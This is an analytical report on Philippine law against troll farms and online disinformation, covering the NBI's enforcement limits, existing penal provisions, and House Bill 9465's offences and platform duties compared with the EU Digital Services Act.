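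The Court also struck down a ban on unsolicited commercial messages. One condition for sending them lawfully had been that the sender not disguise the source. The Court held that even junk advertising is legitimate expression, and that people can delete it if they don't want it. Political speech usually gets more protection than advertising, so a law against troll farms would be easier to defend if it targeted deception rather than the volume of posts.

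### Three cases

The NBI needs no new law to pursue a man who poses as an army engineer, courts a woman on Facebook and persuades her to send him 300,000 pesos. This is swindling, known as estafa, under Article 315 of the penal code, and Section 6 of the Cybercrime Prevention Act raises the penalty. Computer-related fraud is a less obvious charge, because it requires unauthorised changes to data or interference with a system, and the man has only typed lies into his own account. If he used a real soldier's name and photographs, he has also committed identity theft, and anyone who knowingly helped him do that is liable too. The victim can give the NBI the messages and the record of the payment.

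An account that uses a real cabinet secretary's name and photograph to announce a fake cash-aid programme would also be fairly easy to prosecute. The Court counted a person's name among the identifying information that the identity theft offence protects. If the account posts a forged government order for people to act on, forgery may apply as well. A parody account would be harder to prosecute, because the Court said the information must be used for an illegitimate purpose.

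In July 2026 the NBI denied social media posts claiming that Matibag had criticised the Iglesia ni Cristo, an influential church (Villeza, 2026, *NBI chief disowns anti-INC online posts*). Someone who invents a quotation uses the official's name but doesn't necessarily pretend to be him, as someone running a false account in his name does. Libel might be the better charge if the words discredit him.

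The difficult case is a PR firm that invents 200 people and has them post that a governor is kind and works hard. Identity theft requires information "belonging to another", and these people don't exist. The scheme isn't fraud, because the firm hasn't cheated readers out of money, or forgery, because nobody relies on the accounts for legal purposes. The posts don't defame anyone, because they are praise, and they aren't false news, because they are opinion. Even during the 2025 campaign, the firm could probably have used Comelec's exemption to avoid registering the accounts.

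A determined prosecutor could try some older offences. Article 178 of the penal code punishes the public use of a fictitious name to hide a crime, evade a judgment or cause damage. It sets a lighter penalty for concealing one's true name and personal circumstances. Read literally, the lighter offence might cover the firm's staff, but it might also cover everyone who posts under a pseudonym, so a court would probably hesitate to apply it. Article 154 has a clause on anonymous publications, but it lists books, pamphlets, periodicals and leaflets, not online posts. An identity theft charge becomes possible again if the firm took its profile pictures from real people, but the firm can easily avoid this by using AI-generated faces.

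If the 200 personas instead falsely accuse the governor's rival of stealing relief goods, whoever wrote the accusation could face a libel charge. Article 147 of the penal code also punishes the founders and directors of an association organised to commit crimes under the code, which include libel, so managers who set up a firm to libel people might be liable for organising it. Under the Cybercrime Prevention Act, a company can also be fined up to 10 million pesos when someone in a leading position commits a cybercrime on its behalf. These provisions address organised wrongdoing, but they all require an underlying crime or, under Article 147, a purpose "contrary to public morals", which would be a weak basis for prosecuting political praise.

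The lack of an underlying crime also limits what the NBI can find out. To obtain a subscriber's details, investigators need a court warrant and a valid complaint that the authorities have docketed and assigned for investigation. The company then has 72 hours to comply. If the people running the 200 accounts have committed no apparent offence, the NBI has no good basis for a warrant to make Meta identify them. It would then struggle to discover whether the accounts conceal something worse, such as payment with public money. On this point, Matibag's complaint about lacking "legal cover" is justified. HB 9465 focuses on falsehood, so it would not obviously solve the problem.

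### Removals and prosecutions

The NBI doesn't need a warrant to get fake accounts removed through Meta, because Meta's own rules forbid them. Matibag became director on 19 February 2026, so his figure of more than 2,000 removals by 23 May averages a little over 20 a day. He said some of the people behind the accounts were facing charges or under investigation, but he didn't say how many, or how many of the accounts were political.

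In 2021, Meta told senators it had a similar arrangement with the police, with a special email address for reports that it would prioritize. After Disini, the Department of Justice can't block a post on its own authority, but a request to Meta can have much the same result without a judge. Removals probably hurt a scam more than a troll farm, because the scammer loses contact with the victim. At the troll manager's price of 200 pesos an account, replacing all 2,000 accounts would cost 400,000 pesos, or about $7,000.

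The cases over President Marcos's health are a better test of the criminal law. Photographs of what appeared to be his CT scan results from St. Luke's Medical Center had spread online, showing a diagnosis of diverticulitis, a common intestinal condition. Officials allege that someone fabricated the document. In April, Matibag said the authorities had filed cases against several people, including Jeffrey Celis, Jay Sonza and Jack Argota (Divina, 2026, *NBI eyes more charges over fake news on Marcos health*).

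By then, new posts were claiming that Marcos was in hospital or dead. Matibag said the NBI had noticed "coordinated efforts" to spread these claims and had worked with Meta and the government's Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center to trace them. The bureau was investigating at least 12 accounts and planned to issue subpoenas. Five weeks later, in May, he said the NBI had no legal basis to go after troll farms. The two statements are consistent if he meant that coordination alone is not an offence. But even without such an offence, the NBI was already building cases in April against what it considered a coordinated network.

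NBI agents arrested Sonza, the former broadcaster, at his home in Quezon City on 30 April. Chua describes the case as cyberlibel, but according to Manila Bulletin's *Matibag* (2026), a Pasay City court issued the warrant for violating Article 154 in relation to Section 6. Manila Bulletin is more likely to be right, since it names the court and the offence and was reporting on an NBI press conference. To convict Sonza of libel, prosecutors would have had to show that attributing a bowel condition to the president discredits him, and prove malice towards a public figure. Under Article 154, they must show that the news was false and could endanger public order or damage the State's interest or credit.

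Sonza posted bail of 10,000 pesos. No verdict has been reported in his case, nor any outcome for Celis or Argota. No charges have been reported against the people behind the other 12 accounts. Until a court rules, it is unclear how securely Article 154 covers posts like these.

Matibag also warned that each post could be a separate offence and that people who shared one might be liable, depending on their captions and comments. Disini protects people who merely share a libel, but the Court did not decide whether someone who shares false news has "published" it under Article 154. The Court's concern about frightening ordinary users seems to apply to sharing either.

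The rumours continued after the charges. In June, VERA Files' *Posts of Marcos rushed to hospital as Blue Ribbon hearing starts CLICKBAIT* (2026) debunked more Facebook posts about a supposed medical emergency. The posts used an AI-generated image that fact-checkers had already exposed. There is no sign that any of the accused were behind them, so they are weak evidence about whether prosecution deters people.

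The authorities have also used cyberlibel against claims they considered coordinated. In June, the NBI dismissed allegations by 18 former bodyguards that they had delivered suitcases of cash to officials (Kabagani, 2026, *NBI dismisses '18 bodyguards' claims as 'coordinated narrative'*). By late July, the Department of Justice had approved the indictment of the 18 and a lawyer, Levito Baligod, for perjury and cyberlibel (Ghio Ong, 2026, *DOJ indicts Baligod, 18 Zaldy Co 'bagmen'*). An indictment does not establish guilt, and this case was easier to bring than one against a troll farm because the authorities already knew who had made the allegations.

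### Missing law or missing evidence?

Two days after Matibag spoke, the national police backed the call for new legislation. Manila Bulletin's *PNP backs calls for laws beefing up drive vs troll farms* (2026) quotes their chief, General Jose Melencio Nartatez Jr., as saying that existing laws "must continuously evolve" to keep up with troll operations and deepfakes. The police were concerned that the cybercrime and libel laws often weren't enough for large, coordinated operations that use AI. But Nartatez accepted that current laws gave the police a basis for action, and he said their Anti-Cybercrime Group would do more to monitor and dismantle suspected troll farms. His view that the police can already act is hard to reconcile with Matibag's position, because the police and the NBI enforce the same cybercrime law.

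At a Senate hearing in January 2022, the Department of Justice's representative said that Section 6 was broad enough to cover crimes on social media. The department recommended stronger enforcement and making internet service providers meet their existing obligations. It had no figures on how many cases involved social media, so senators couldn't tell how well the law was working. The department's argument is sound for conduct that is already criminal, but Section 6 only raises penalties for existing crimes, so it doesn't help with the 200 flattering personas.

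Other witnesses at the Senate hearings described problems with gathering evidence that a new offence would only partly solve. Meta said the police had difficulty because they needed a warrant for information such as IP addresses, which can help locate a user. Cabañes said campaigns are designed to look uncoordinated. Yvonne Chua, a journalism professor at the University of the Philippines, said paid trolls were visible but the people who produced the content were hard to identify. A troll-farm offence could give investigators grounds for a warrant, but they would still have to connect an account to its operator, and the operator to a client who may have paid in cash.

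The senators concluded that the country needed both better enforcement and new laws. They proposed SIM card registration, which Congress passed later in 2022, and identity checks for social media users. They did not propose making it a crime to run a troll farm, but they recommended that people who hire digital campaigners should be required to disclose what they commissioned, how much they paid and who was involved. If such a rule applied to the governor in the example, she would have to disclose the 200 personas even if everything they posted was true.

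## What would the House bill make a crime?

HB 9465 would punish people who spread false information to cause serious harm, along with anyone who finances, directs or materially assists them. It would also make it a crime to run networks of fake accounts, work covertly for a foreign state, impersonate public bodies or the media, or release deceptive AI media without disclosure. Several of these offences could apply to a troll farm that tried to start a panic, but probably none would apply to one that only praised a governor.

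The House began debating the bill before putting the text on its website, as CMFR points out, and accounts of it still conflict in places. Human Rights Watch quoted the main offence at length on 2 June, the day before the final vote. Rappler's 29 May analysis, which the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished as *Sandro Marcos' anti-disinfo bill is revised but fears linger* (2026), quotes several of the exemptions. Journalists have mostly summarised the other provisions, so the exact wording of some offences is uncertain.

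The substitute bill is narrower than the one Sandro Marcos filed in 2025, which defined "fake news" to include false or misleading information that might "sow confusion". The substitute drops that term and doesn't count confusion alone as harm. Nikko Balbedina, an editor at PressOne.PH who sat on the working group, told Rappler that the improvements were significant, though he still thought the bill would be easy to turn into a weapon.

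### The offences

The most detailed list is in Manila Bulletin's *Fake news peddlers beware* (2026), which covers the second reading.

| Offence | Conduct | What else prosecutors would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Publishing, disseminating, financing, directing or materially assisting it | Knowledge that it is false or reckless disregard for the truth, and specific intent to cause verifiable public harm or a serious threat to national security |
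| Troll networks | Running troll farms, bot networks, fake account networks or similar operations | Intent to deceive people and distort public debate, and to do concrete harm or put national security at risk |
| Synthetic media | Releasing AI-made or altered images, video or audio without adequate disclosure | Knowledge that the material is deceptive, and specific intent to cause public harm or threaten national security |
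| Foreign influence | Spreading disinformation for a foreign state, intelligence service, military actor or foreign-funded covert operation | A serious threat to national security |
| Impersonation | Posing as a government agency, court, election body, emergency authority, school, media organisation or real person to spread disinformation | Public harm or a threat to national security |

The false information offence covers everyone in the chain that Ong and Cabañes described, because it applies to the operator who publishes, the strategist who directs and the client who finances. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Philippines* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, the ban applies to any "natural or juridical person". A PR firm and its staff could therefore both be defendants.

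According to Bulatlat's summary, the bill defines false information as anything that someone fabricates, manipulates or presents as fact to mislead the public. It defines disinformation as false or misleading factual information that someone creates, alters or spreads knowing it is false. The foreign influence and impersonation offences concern disinformation, so they seem to require that the offender actually knew the information was false.

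Manila Bulletin's summary doesn't mention specific intent for either of those offences. If the bill doesn't require it, someone who impersonated a disaster agency could be guilty without having wanted to hurt anyone. But prosecutors would apparently have to show that the disinformation caused harm or threatened national security, whereas the main offence depends on what the person intended.

The foreign influence offence would not cover all covert foreign influence. Praise for China is opinion, so a campaign like the pro-Beijing one that Rappler documented would not count as disinformation if it only praised China, even if it was secretly paid for. A false report that a Philippine ship had fired first in a clash at sea might count, if prosecutors could also show a serious threat to national security.

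### What prosecutors would have to prove

Lordan Suan, the sponsor, said during the floor debate that the bill "does not punish falsehood alone". He said a conviction would require "three independent elements": actual knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth, specific intent to cause harm, and a "demonstrable nexus" to verifiable public harm or a national security threat.

The bill almost certainly still covers recklessness, although Cepeda writes in the Straits Times that a conviction requires actual knowledge that the information is false. The offence as Human Rights Watch quotes it includes "reckless disregard for its truth" as an alternative to knowledge, and Suan used almost the same words in his sponsorship speech, which Manila Bulletin (2026) posted as a video. The House amended the bill before approving it that night, so the speech alone doesn't show what the approved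 version says. But Human Rights Watch was writing a week later, and members cannot change a bill at third reading. CMFR's review of the criticism in August also lists "reckless disregard" among the terms that Arlene Brosas, a former representative, considered open to political misuse.

The confusion may come from the phrase "knowingly and willfully", which also appears in accounts of the main offence. The two phrases are compatible, because a person can knowingly publish a post without caring whether it is true. Manila Bulletin's report on the final vote mentions only "knowingly and willfully", perhaps to save space.

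None of these accounts defines reckless disregard. A court would probably start from the serious-doubt test used in libel cases about public figures. Under that test, someone who forgot to check would not be reckless. The recklessness alternative would still help prosecutors, who rarely have a message in which the accused admits to lying. They might instead show that he had read the official denial and kept posting.

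Specific intent would be harder to prove, because it normally requires that the person was trying to cause the harm, not just that they foresaw it. The YouTubers who profited from false stories about Duterte's arrest may have known they were false, but could argue that they only wanted the money. A judge can infer intent from the circumstances, but would find that easier with a false bomb threat than with a false story about a court in The Hague.

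The harm must be "material" and "concrete", and "mere offense" doesn't count. According to Human Rights Watch, it may include imminent or demonstrable danger to people's lives, large and measurable economic losses, and obstruction of critical infrastructure or public services, including essential government work. Damage to reputation is not among these examples, although Suan spoke of lies that "destroy reputations" when he introduced the bill. The wording "may include" means other kinds of harm could count. Prosecutors could rely on a serious threat to national security instead of public harm, and critics consider both terms too vague.

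It is unclear whether a post would have to be capable of causing the harm. Suppose a man with 12 followers posts a false tsunami warning, hoping to cause a stampede, and nobody sees it. He would be guilty under the passage Human Rights Watch quotes, which requires only that he intended the harm. Suan called the link to harm an independent element of the crime, so by his reading the man might be acquitted. Philippine courts sometimes consult the record of debates when a law is ambiguous, but they start from its wording.

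### Penalties and exemptions

The main offence would carry 6 to 12 years in prison and a fine of 500,000 to 2 million pesos (about $8,000 to $32,500). Human Rights Watch lists the two penalties together, and GMA News' *House OKs bill punishing fake news peddlers with prison term, P2M fine* describes the prison term as coming "on top of" the fine. Bulatlat gives the penalty as prison and a fine "or both", which might let a judge impose only a fine, but its wording is muddled, so the other two reports are more likely to be right.

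The bill's minimum prison term would equal the current maximum for spreading false news online under Article 154 of the penal code. But Article 154 doesn't require intent to cause harm. If both laws were in force, prosecutors could choose between a charge under Article 154, which is easier to prove, and one under the new law, which would carry a much heavier sentence.

Earlier House proposals listed aggravating circumstances that would bring the maximum penalty of 12 years in prison and a 2 million peso fine. Manila Bulletin's *Up to P2 M fine against fake news peddlers pushed in House* (2025) describes a bill whose list included interference with elections, disaster response or peace negotiations. The list also covered officials, journalists and influencers with at least 50,000 followers who knowingly used their platforms to spread disinformation. Manila Bulletin's *Fake news spreaders face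 P2 M fine under House bill* (2025), published three months earlier, describes a similar list. Under both, using troll farms or bots increased the penalty for fake news, whereas HB 9465 lists troll networks among the prohibited acts.

It is doubtful that HB 9465 kept the provision on journalists. A CMFR article reports Carlo Nazareno of the digital rights group Democracy.net.ph as saying that being a "media personality" is an aggravating circumstance under "the bill". But the article also reports his criticism of a Senate version, and doesn't make clear which text he meant here. The detailed accounts of HB 9465 don't mention any aggravating circumstances. Nazareno may have been describing one of the other proposals, since Chua found that several of them would punish journalists more heavily.

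The bill protects political opinion, criticism of the government, officials and candidates, satire, journalistic inquiry, investigative reporting, editorial judgment, whistleblowing, public interest advocacy, commentary, and academic, artistic and religious expression. Another clause protects "inadvertent errors made in good faith and subsequently corrected", humour clearly identified as such, and legitimate political organising or online advocacy.

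Most of this speech would be lawful under the main offence, because an honest critic doesn't intend to cause concrete harm with a falsehood. The list might help a defendant get a weak case dismissed early, but it could also cause disputes. The good-faith clause doesn't cover an uncorrected error, although the person who made it still wouldn't have the required intent. Satire is on the main list without conditions, but the clause on humour requires a clear label, and much satire works by looking real at first.

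The bill exempts "mere liking, sharing, forwarding, or reposting" unless the person actually knows that the content is false and specifically intends it to harm the public. Recklessness could therefore be enough to convict someone who writes a false post, but not someone who only shares it. Manila Bulletin adds that prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person knowingly and materially took part.

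That exemption would still leave paid amplifiers open to prosecution. An operator who shared a false story from 400 accounts could go to prison if she knew it was false and intended the harm, whereas the Disini ruling protects her if she only shares a libel. The Supreme Court had left room for Congress to treat organised amplification differently from an ordinary user's reaction, as the bill would.

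### Four cases

In a hypothetical case, a strategist has an operator post a fake evacuation order during a typhoon. The order, attributed to the city's disaster office, is for residents of a riverside district to leave by midnight over a bridge that is already under water.

If **the operator** knew that the order was fake, the main dispute would be about her intent. Sending families onto a flooded bridge creates an imminent risk to life, which is the kind of harm the bill covers. She could say that she was working for a daily rate and didn't want anyone hurt. A judge might not believe her, since a false order to cross a flooded bridge has few harmless purposes. But operators don't always know what a task is for, and one who received the text without explanation might have thought it was real. If her account posed as the disaster office and people were hurt, she could also be charged with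 impersonation.

She could already face prosecution under Article 154, because false news of an evacuation may endanger public order. HB 9465 would mainly add a longer sentence, but prosecutors would have to prove what she intended.

The client is the governor's rival, who wants the relief effort to collapse. If he approved the post and paid for it, he committed the offence by financing it, even though he never used an account himself. The penal code already treats a person who induces someone else to commit a crime as a principal, so adding financing changes the law less than it seems to. It would help most against a backer who knowingly supplied the money but left the instructions to others.

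He would have a much better defence if he had asked only for "something to embarrass the governor" and the strategist had thought of the evacuation order herself, because he wouldn't have known about the falsehood. Prosecutors could argue that he was reckless about the truth, but that wouldn't establish an intent to cause harm, and embarrassing a governor isn't a concrete public harm. A businessman who paid the invoice believing it was for "event support" would not be guilty. The bill covers clients, but a client who avoids hearing the details would be hard to convict.

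**The user who reposts it.** A woman in the district sees the post, believes it and shares it with the caption "Leave now!" She is not guilty under HB 9465, because she doesn't know the order is false and is trying to keep her neighbours safe. If she learns the truth an hour later and leaves the post up, that looks worse but still doesn't show she wanted to cause harm. But if Article 154 remained in force, the exemption might not protect her from the liability for sharing that Matibag warned about in April.

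**The network that posts praise.** The PR firm uses its 200 invented people to post that the governor sent rescue crews, which is true, but leaves out that they came two days late. A prosecutor could argue that the invented people are themselves false information, since the firm fabricated them to mislead the public. But the firm intends to make the governor popular, not to risk lives, cause economic loss or obstruct public services. The posts are also political opinion or commentary, which the bill expressly protects.

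The result would be the same if the praise were false. If the 200 accounts claimed that the governor had personally carried children out of the flood, the firm would be lying but not intending concrete harm. Most of the short partisan comments in Operation High Five would also lack that intent. The harm requirement therefore excludes even more ordinary political trolling than the falsehood requirement does.

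### How much of this did the NBI ask for?

HB 9465 names the coordinated behaviour that Matibag wanted to pursue, but accounts differ on what else an offender must do. Rappler's summary in the MEXC repost says only that the bill explicitly bans troll farms engaged in coordinated inauthentic behaviour. On that description alone, the ban would cover the 200 flattering accounts. Bulatlat describes the offence as financing or operating troll networks to spread false information. Manila Bulletin refers to operations meant both to deceive people and to cause concrete harm or endanger national security, and doesn't mention a false statement.

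The difference would matter if 300 fake customers correctly posted that a small bank had missed a payment, hoping to start a run on it. As Manila Bulletin describes the bill, this could be a crime, because the network deceives people about who is speaking and aims to cause a measurable economic loss. As Bulatlat describes it, this probably wouldn't be a crime unless a court treated the fake customers as the false information. The bill may therefore punish coordination even when the posts contain no false claim, but probably only if the network intends serious harm. Manila Bulletin describes the offence in the most detail, and a harm requirement fits Suan's repeated assurances about a high threshold better than an outright ban on coordinated accounts does.

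The NBI also wanted the law to cover fake accounts. No description of HB 9465 suggests that opening one would be an offence in itself, and using one would be an offence only as part of a harmful operation or an impersonation. Matibag was concerned about the privacy of people who appear in fabricated videos, whereas the bill's AI clause requires an intent to harm the public or threaten national security.

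A new offence would give investigators some of the legal basis Matibag said they lacked. If a network spread a fake evacuation order, the NBI could cite both the network offence and Article 154 when seeking a warrant for the network's subscriber details. It would still have no apparent crime to cite for the accounts praising the governor.

None of the reported provisions gives the NBI the power to monitor accounts. Karapatan, a human rights group that opposes the bill, contends in *Sandro Marcos' bill on digital media strengthens State censorship* that the bill would let the executive "closely monitor" content and remove it without a court order, but doesn't identify a clause that would allow this. The closest reported provision would require platforms to make internal data accessible for "oversight and audits", according to Human Rights Watch. This requirement is part of the system for regulating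 platforms, which the DICT would run. It isn't reported to give NBI agents access to the data or let them watch for troll farms before they suspect a crime.

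## What would platforms have to do, and who would supervise them?

HB 9465 would require online platforms to set up an office in the Philippines, give users reasons for removing their posts, and disclose paid political content. The largest platforms would also undergo yearly audits and risk fines of up to 6% of their Philippine revenue. The Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), whose secretary the president appoints, would supervise them. The scheme looks much like the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), but without an independent regulator.

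### Duties for every platform

The bill's "digital platforms" include social networks, messaging services and content-sharing sites, according to the Rappler analysis that MEXC republished. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Media Anti-False Information Act (HB 9465) including design requirements* also lists search services. Any platform operating in the Philippines would need a legal entity or permanent office there, where the authorities could serve summonses and other official notices.

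Balbedina, the editor who sat on the working group, welcomed the requirement for a local office despite his doubts about the bill. NBI agents with a warrant for subscriber details could take it to that office. They would still need a suspected crime to get the warrant, and the parent company might hold the data abroad. A local office also puts employees within reach of a government unhappy with the company. A small foreign forum run by volunteers might block Filipino users rather than pay for an office, and no account of the bill mentions an exemption for small services.

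Each platform would have to run a "notice-and-action" system, through which people report unlawful content and the platform decides what to do about it. It would have to explain any removal or restriction to the user and offer an appeal. Human Rights Watch complains that the bill requires platforms to give users an "SoR" without defining the term. It almost certainly means "statement of reasons", the DSA's name for a notice explaining what a platform did to a user's post, on what legal or contractual ground, and how to contest it. Congress could easily add a definition, but until it does, a platform could argue that a one-line message is enough.

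A user who lost an appeal within the platform could take the dispute to an independent out-of-court settlement body accredited by the DICT. The bill would also ban manipulative interface designs, often called dark patterns, such as a consent screen that makes the "refuse" button hard to find.

The duty most relevant to troll farms is disclosure. Manila Bulletin reports that platforms would have to disclose sponsored content, political advertisements and paid campaigns, and submit a transparency report to the DICT every year. Platforms can easily disclose the advertisements they sell. But in the invented typhoon campaign, the strategist pays influencers directly, so the payment doesn't go through the platform. The rule would expose such deals only if influencers had to declare them and somebody checked.

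Strict disclosure rules can also lead platforms to stop selling political advertisements, as Meta and Google did in the EU when new transparency rules took effect in October 2025. HB 9465's requirement seems lighter, so the companies might not do the same in the Philippines. If they did, campaigns would have even more reason to pay influencers secretly.

### Very large platforms and fines

A platform would count as very large if its average monthly active users equaled at least 10% of the national population. The 2024 census counted about 112.7 million people, so the threshold would be roughly 11.3 million users. The Post quotes Senator JV Ejercito as saying that 86.75 million Filipinos, or 73.4% of the population, used social media at the start of 2024. Those figures imply a population of 118.2 million and a threshold of 11.8 million. A platform with 11.5 million users would therefore be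 very large by the census but not by the senator's figures, so the law or its regulations would need to specify which population estimate to use.

Either way, a platform would need only about one in eight of the country's social media users to qualify. Facebook easily would. X is much smaller in the Philippines and might not, but the DICT could also designate platforms under its own "risk-based thresholds". That power could help against a small service that hosts many fake accounts, but it also means that falling below the 10% figure gives a platform less protection.

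Very large platforms would have to assess their systemic risks (harms that arise from how the whole service works) every year and plan how to reduce them. They would pay for an independent annual audit, appoint a senior compliance officer, and name a liaison officer to deal with the DICT on takedown requests.

They would also have to give data to "vetted researchers", which could improve the evidence on troll farms. Gaw and Bunquin's team had to infer from public behaviour that someone had commissioned the accounts they studied. A platform can see whether 50 accounts log in from the same phone, although this wouldn't show who commissioned them. Manila Bulletin lists researcher access only among the duties of very large platforms, so smaller ones could apparently refuse it.

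A first offence would apparently bring a warning or an order to comply, because Bulatlat reports that the fines of 1 million to 10 million pesos (about $16,000 to $162,000) apply to second and later offences. The DICT could fine a very large platform up to 6% of its annual gross revenue in the Philippines. Bulatlat and Manila Bulletin both limit the figure to Philippine revenue, but Human Rights Watch does not mention that limit.

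A hypothetical platform might earn 20 billion pesos a year in the Philippines and 5 trillion pesos worldwide. The ordinary maximum fine of 10 million pesos would equal less than four and a half hours of its Philippine revenue. The 6% ceiling would be 1.2 billion pesos, or about $19.5 million. Under the DSA, which bases the 6% on worldwide turnover, the ceiling would be 300 billion pesos, 250 times as much.

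The higher fine may also be hard to impose. Manila Bulletin says it applies to "grave or repeated" violations, but Human Rights Watch quotes the text as "grave and repeated", and Bulatlat uses the same wording. The quotation is better evidence than Manila Bulletin's paraphrase. If it is accurate, a platform that ignored every report during an election campaign could argue that it had committed only one grave violation and owed at most 10 million pesos.

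### The European model

HB 9465's platform duties are much closer to those in the DSA, which has applied in full since February 2024, than to those in Singapore's law on online falsehoods. Some supporters compare the bill with the Singapore law, Cepeda reports. That law lets ministers order corrections and removals directly.

| | HB 9465 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Very large platform | Monthly users equal to 10% of the population, or other criteria set by the DICT | 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population |
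| Local presence | Legal entity or permanent office | A legal representative, for companies with no EU establishment |
| Small companies | No reported exemption | Exempt from most duties of online platforms |
| Private messaging | Included among the platforms | Outside most duties of online platforms |
| Who supervises | The DICT | The European Commission for very large platforms, mainly national regulators for the rest |
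| Who approves appeal bodies | The DICT | National regulators |
| Who vets researchers | The DICT or the National Privacy Commission | National regulators |
| Highest fine | 6% of Philippine revenue | 6% of worldwide turnover |

The difference over messaging could matter a great deal, because a platform can review a reported public post but can't read a private message on an encrypted service unless a participant sends it in. None of the reported provisions explains how the duties would apply to encrypted messages. The DSA also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post, a limit that accounts of HB 9465 don't mention.

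The DSA requires its national regulators to act free from outside influence, including instructions from their own governments. The Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, is the EU's executive, so the arrangement isn't fully independent. But a national government that dislikes a post can't order one of its own departments to fine Facebook under the DSA.

Such fines can also target how a platform operates rather than individual posts. In December 2025 the European Commission imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million on X, for the misleading design of the platform's blue check marks, gaps in its advertising archive and barriers to researchers' access to data. A regulator that used HB 9465 in this way could make covert campaigns easier to study without deciding whether anyone's post was true.

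### The DICT and takedown requests

The DICT would publish the criteria for very large platforms every year, decide which companies met them, receive the transparency reports and impose the fines. It would also accredit the bodies that hear users' appeals. The Council for People's Development and Governance, a network of non-government organisations, sees a conflict of interest in this and fears that only "state-aligned entities" would get accreditation, according to Bulatlat.

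During the floor debate, Representative Renee Co asked how anyone would ensure that the vetted researchers were impartial. Antonino Roman III, one of the sponsors, replied that independent fact-checkers, not these researchers, would verify content. No account of the bill covers who would choose the fact-checkers or what would happen as a result of their findings.

Human Rights Watch adds that the bill specifies no safeguards for personally identifying information in the internal data that platforms would have to open to audits. The reported provisions also don't specify whether the DICT could pass such data to the NBI. If it could, investigators might learn who was behind an account without the warrant they now need.

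Very large platforms would have to coordinate with the DICT on requests to remove or moderate content. The sponsors said on the floor that any person or organisation, including the government, could make these requests.

Suppose that after a typhoon a resident posts that the governor's relief packs contain expired rice, and the governor's office reports the post as unlawful false information. Under HB 9465, whether the post is a crime depends on what she knew and intended as well as on whether the claim is false, so the same words could be a crime if a troll operator posted them but lawful if a worried neighbour did. A moderator might be able to find out whether the rice had expired, but has almost no way of knowing what the resident intended.

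If the platform removes the post, it must tell her why, and she can appeal. If it keeps the post up, the governor's office could ask the DICT to raise the matter with the platform's liaison officer. None of the reported provisions requires the platform to then remove the post, and an outright removal order without a judge would conflict with the Disini ruling on blocking online content. But the DICT, which would pass on the request, could also fine the company if it "fails or refuses to comply" with its obligations "without lawful excuse". The bill should state that a platform may lawfully refuse a request after considering it, because otherwise a cautious company will treat many requests as orders.

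This concern has a precedent in 2022, when the National Telecommunications Commission, an agency attached to the DICT, ordered Bulatlat and 25 other websites blocked. Chua reports that a court voided the order in November 2025.

She also describes a case that suggests a different kind of supervisor. The National Privacy Commission facilitated arbitration through which an anti-disinformation group obtained identifying information from Meta about accounts that had "red-tagged" a journalist in Mindanao, meaning they had linked the journalist to communist insurgents. The commission is also attached to the DICT, but its commissioners have fixed terms. The group got the information without a new criminal law, though one case can't show that the method would work against a large troll farm.

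### The Senate's 48-hour proposal

None of the detailed accounts of HB 9465 mentions a deadline for removing content. One Senate proposal would create a stronger supervisor, the Digital Media Integrity Council, which could have content removed within 48 hours if it found that a complaint had "sufficient basis". Carlo Nazareno of Democracy.net.ph, whose criticism CMFR reports, says executive agencies would hold most of the council's seats.

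CMFR calls this "the Senate version" but gives no bill number. Sotto's Senate Bills 191 and 1441 are possible sources because both combine penalties for false information with rules for platforms, but no published account connects either bill to the council. The exact wording of the council's powers is therefore uncertain, as is whether a user could reply before the council decided.

As Nazareno describes it, the council would probably be unconstitutional. Its "sufficient basis" test sounds much like the one the Supreme Court rejected in the Disini ruling. Several agencies would make the decision instead of one, but still without a judge. The deadline would also leave little time to go to court. If the council issued an order on a Friday evening, the post would be gone by Sunday evening, before most courts reopened.

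The Senate bill that would give removal powers to the Department of Justice's Office of Cybercrime has a similar weakness. Deinla, quoted by CIVICUS, says it allows "preventive takedown orders" as well as ordinary ones, and orders to rectify content. It would cover harm to individuals, public order or "national interests".

Such powers could protect politicians as well as the public. The Global Filipino Magazine's *Senator asks if online character attacks on top officials should be taken down fast* describes a Senate hearing at which Padilla asked whether attacks on senior officials' reputations might be a security concern that justified removing posts quickly. He was only asking a question. HB 9465 doesn't list damage to reputation among its examples of public harm, and a final law that combined the bill's platform duties with a Senate removal power could be much broader than the House version.

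### Too much removal or too little liability?

Former representative Arlene Brosas warned that HB 9465's fines of up to 6% of revenue may lead platforms to delete borderline or lawful content. Karapatan argues that the bill would in effect privatise censorship by making companies police Filipinos on the state's behalf.

Platforms would have an incentive to delete disputed posts, because they earn almost nothing from any one post and gain little by defending it. The strength of that incentive would depend on what the DICT could fine. If it could fine platforms only for failing to run a reporting system or publish a transparency report, a platform could keep a disputed post up without risking a fine. If leaving up a post that the DICT considered unlawful also counted as a breach, deleting it would nearly always be safer. The duties to give reasons and hear appeals would counter this incentive,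 but they help only users who appeal, and a post about relief goods may no longer matter by the time the platform restores it.

Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center, a Manila think tank, has the opposite complaint. According to CMFR, he says the bill contains a "liability shield" for social media giants and sets an "insurmountable bar" to treating them as active participants in spreading lies. The published accounts don't quote the clause he means. It may be a version of the DSA's rule that a company isn't liable for what users post unless it knows the material is illegal and fails to act quickly.

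Even without a special clause, the main offence would rarely apply to a platform, because a platform that promotes a false story usually does so to keep people watching, not to cause serious harm. Deinla objects that the bill therefore puts its harshest burden on individual speakers, who face prison, while platforms that amplify and profit from falsehoods face only administrative penalties. She is right about prison, but a fine of 1.2 billion pesos on a platform would be larger than any fine the bill imposes on an individual.

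The two complaints are compatible, because the bill could push platforms to delete too many posts while doing too little about the systems that spread and pay for them. In *Time to regulate big-tech firms behind soc-med platforms in disinformation war*, Sandoval (2026) reports that political scientist Cleve Arguelles called for regulating platform companies months before the House vote, arguing that they profit from disinformation. Deinla says that HB 9465 covers recommender systems, which choose what users see, but press accounts don't explain what platforms would have to change. Sotto's Senate bills would require major platforms to be open about their algorithms, UNTV News reports.

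The sponsors mostly answered the first complaint. Roman said the bill tried to avoid both doing too little, which would let malicious actors cause real harm, and doing too much, which would chill lawful speech. Suan replied that the critics' reasoning, based on distrust of the executive, "swallows every statute ever passed".

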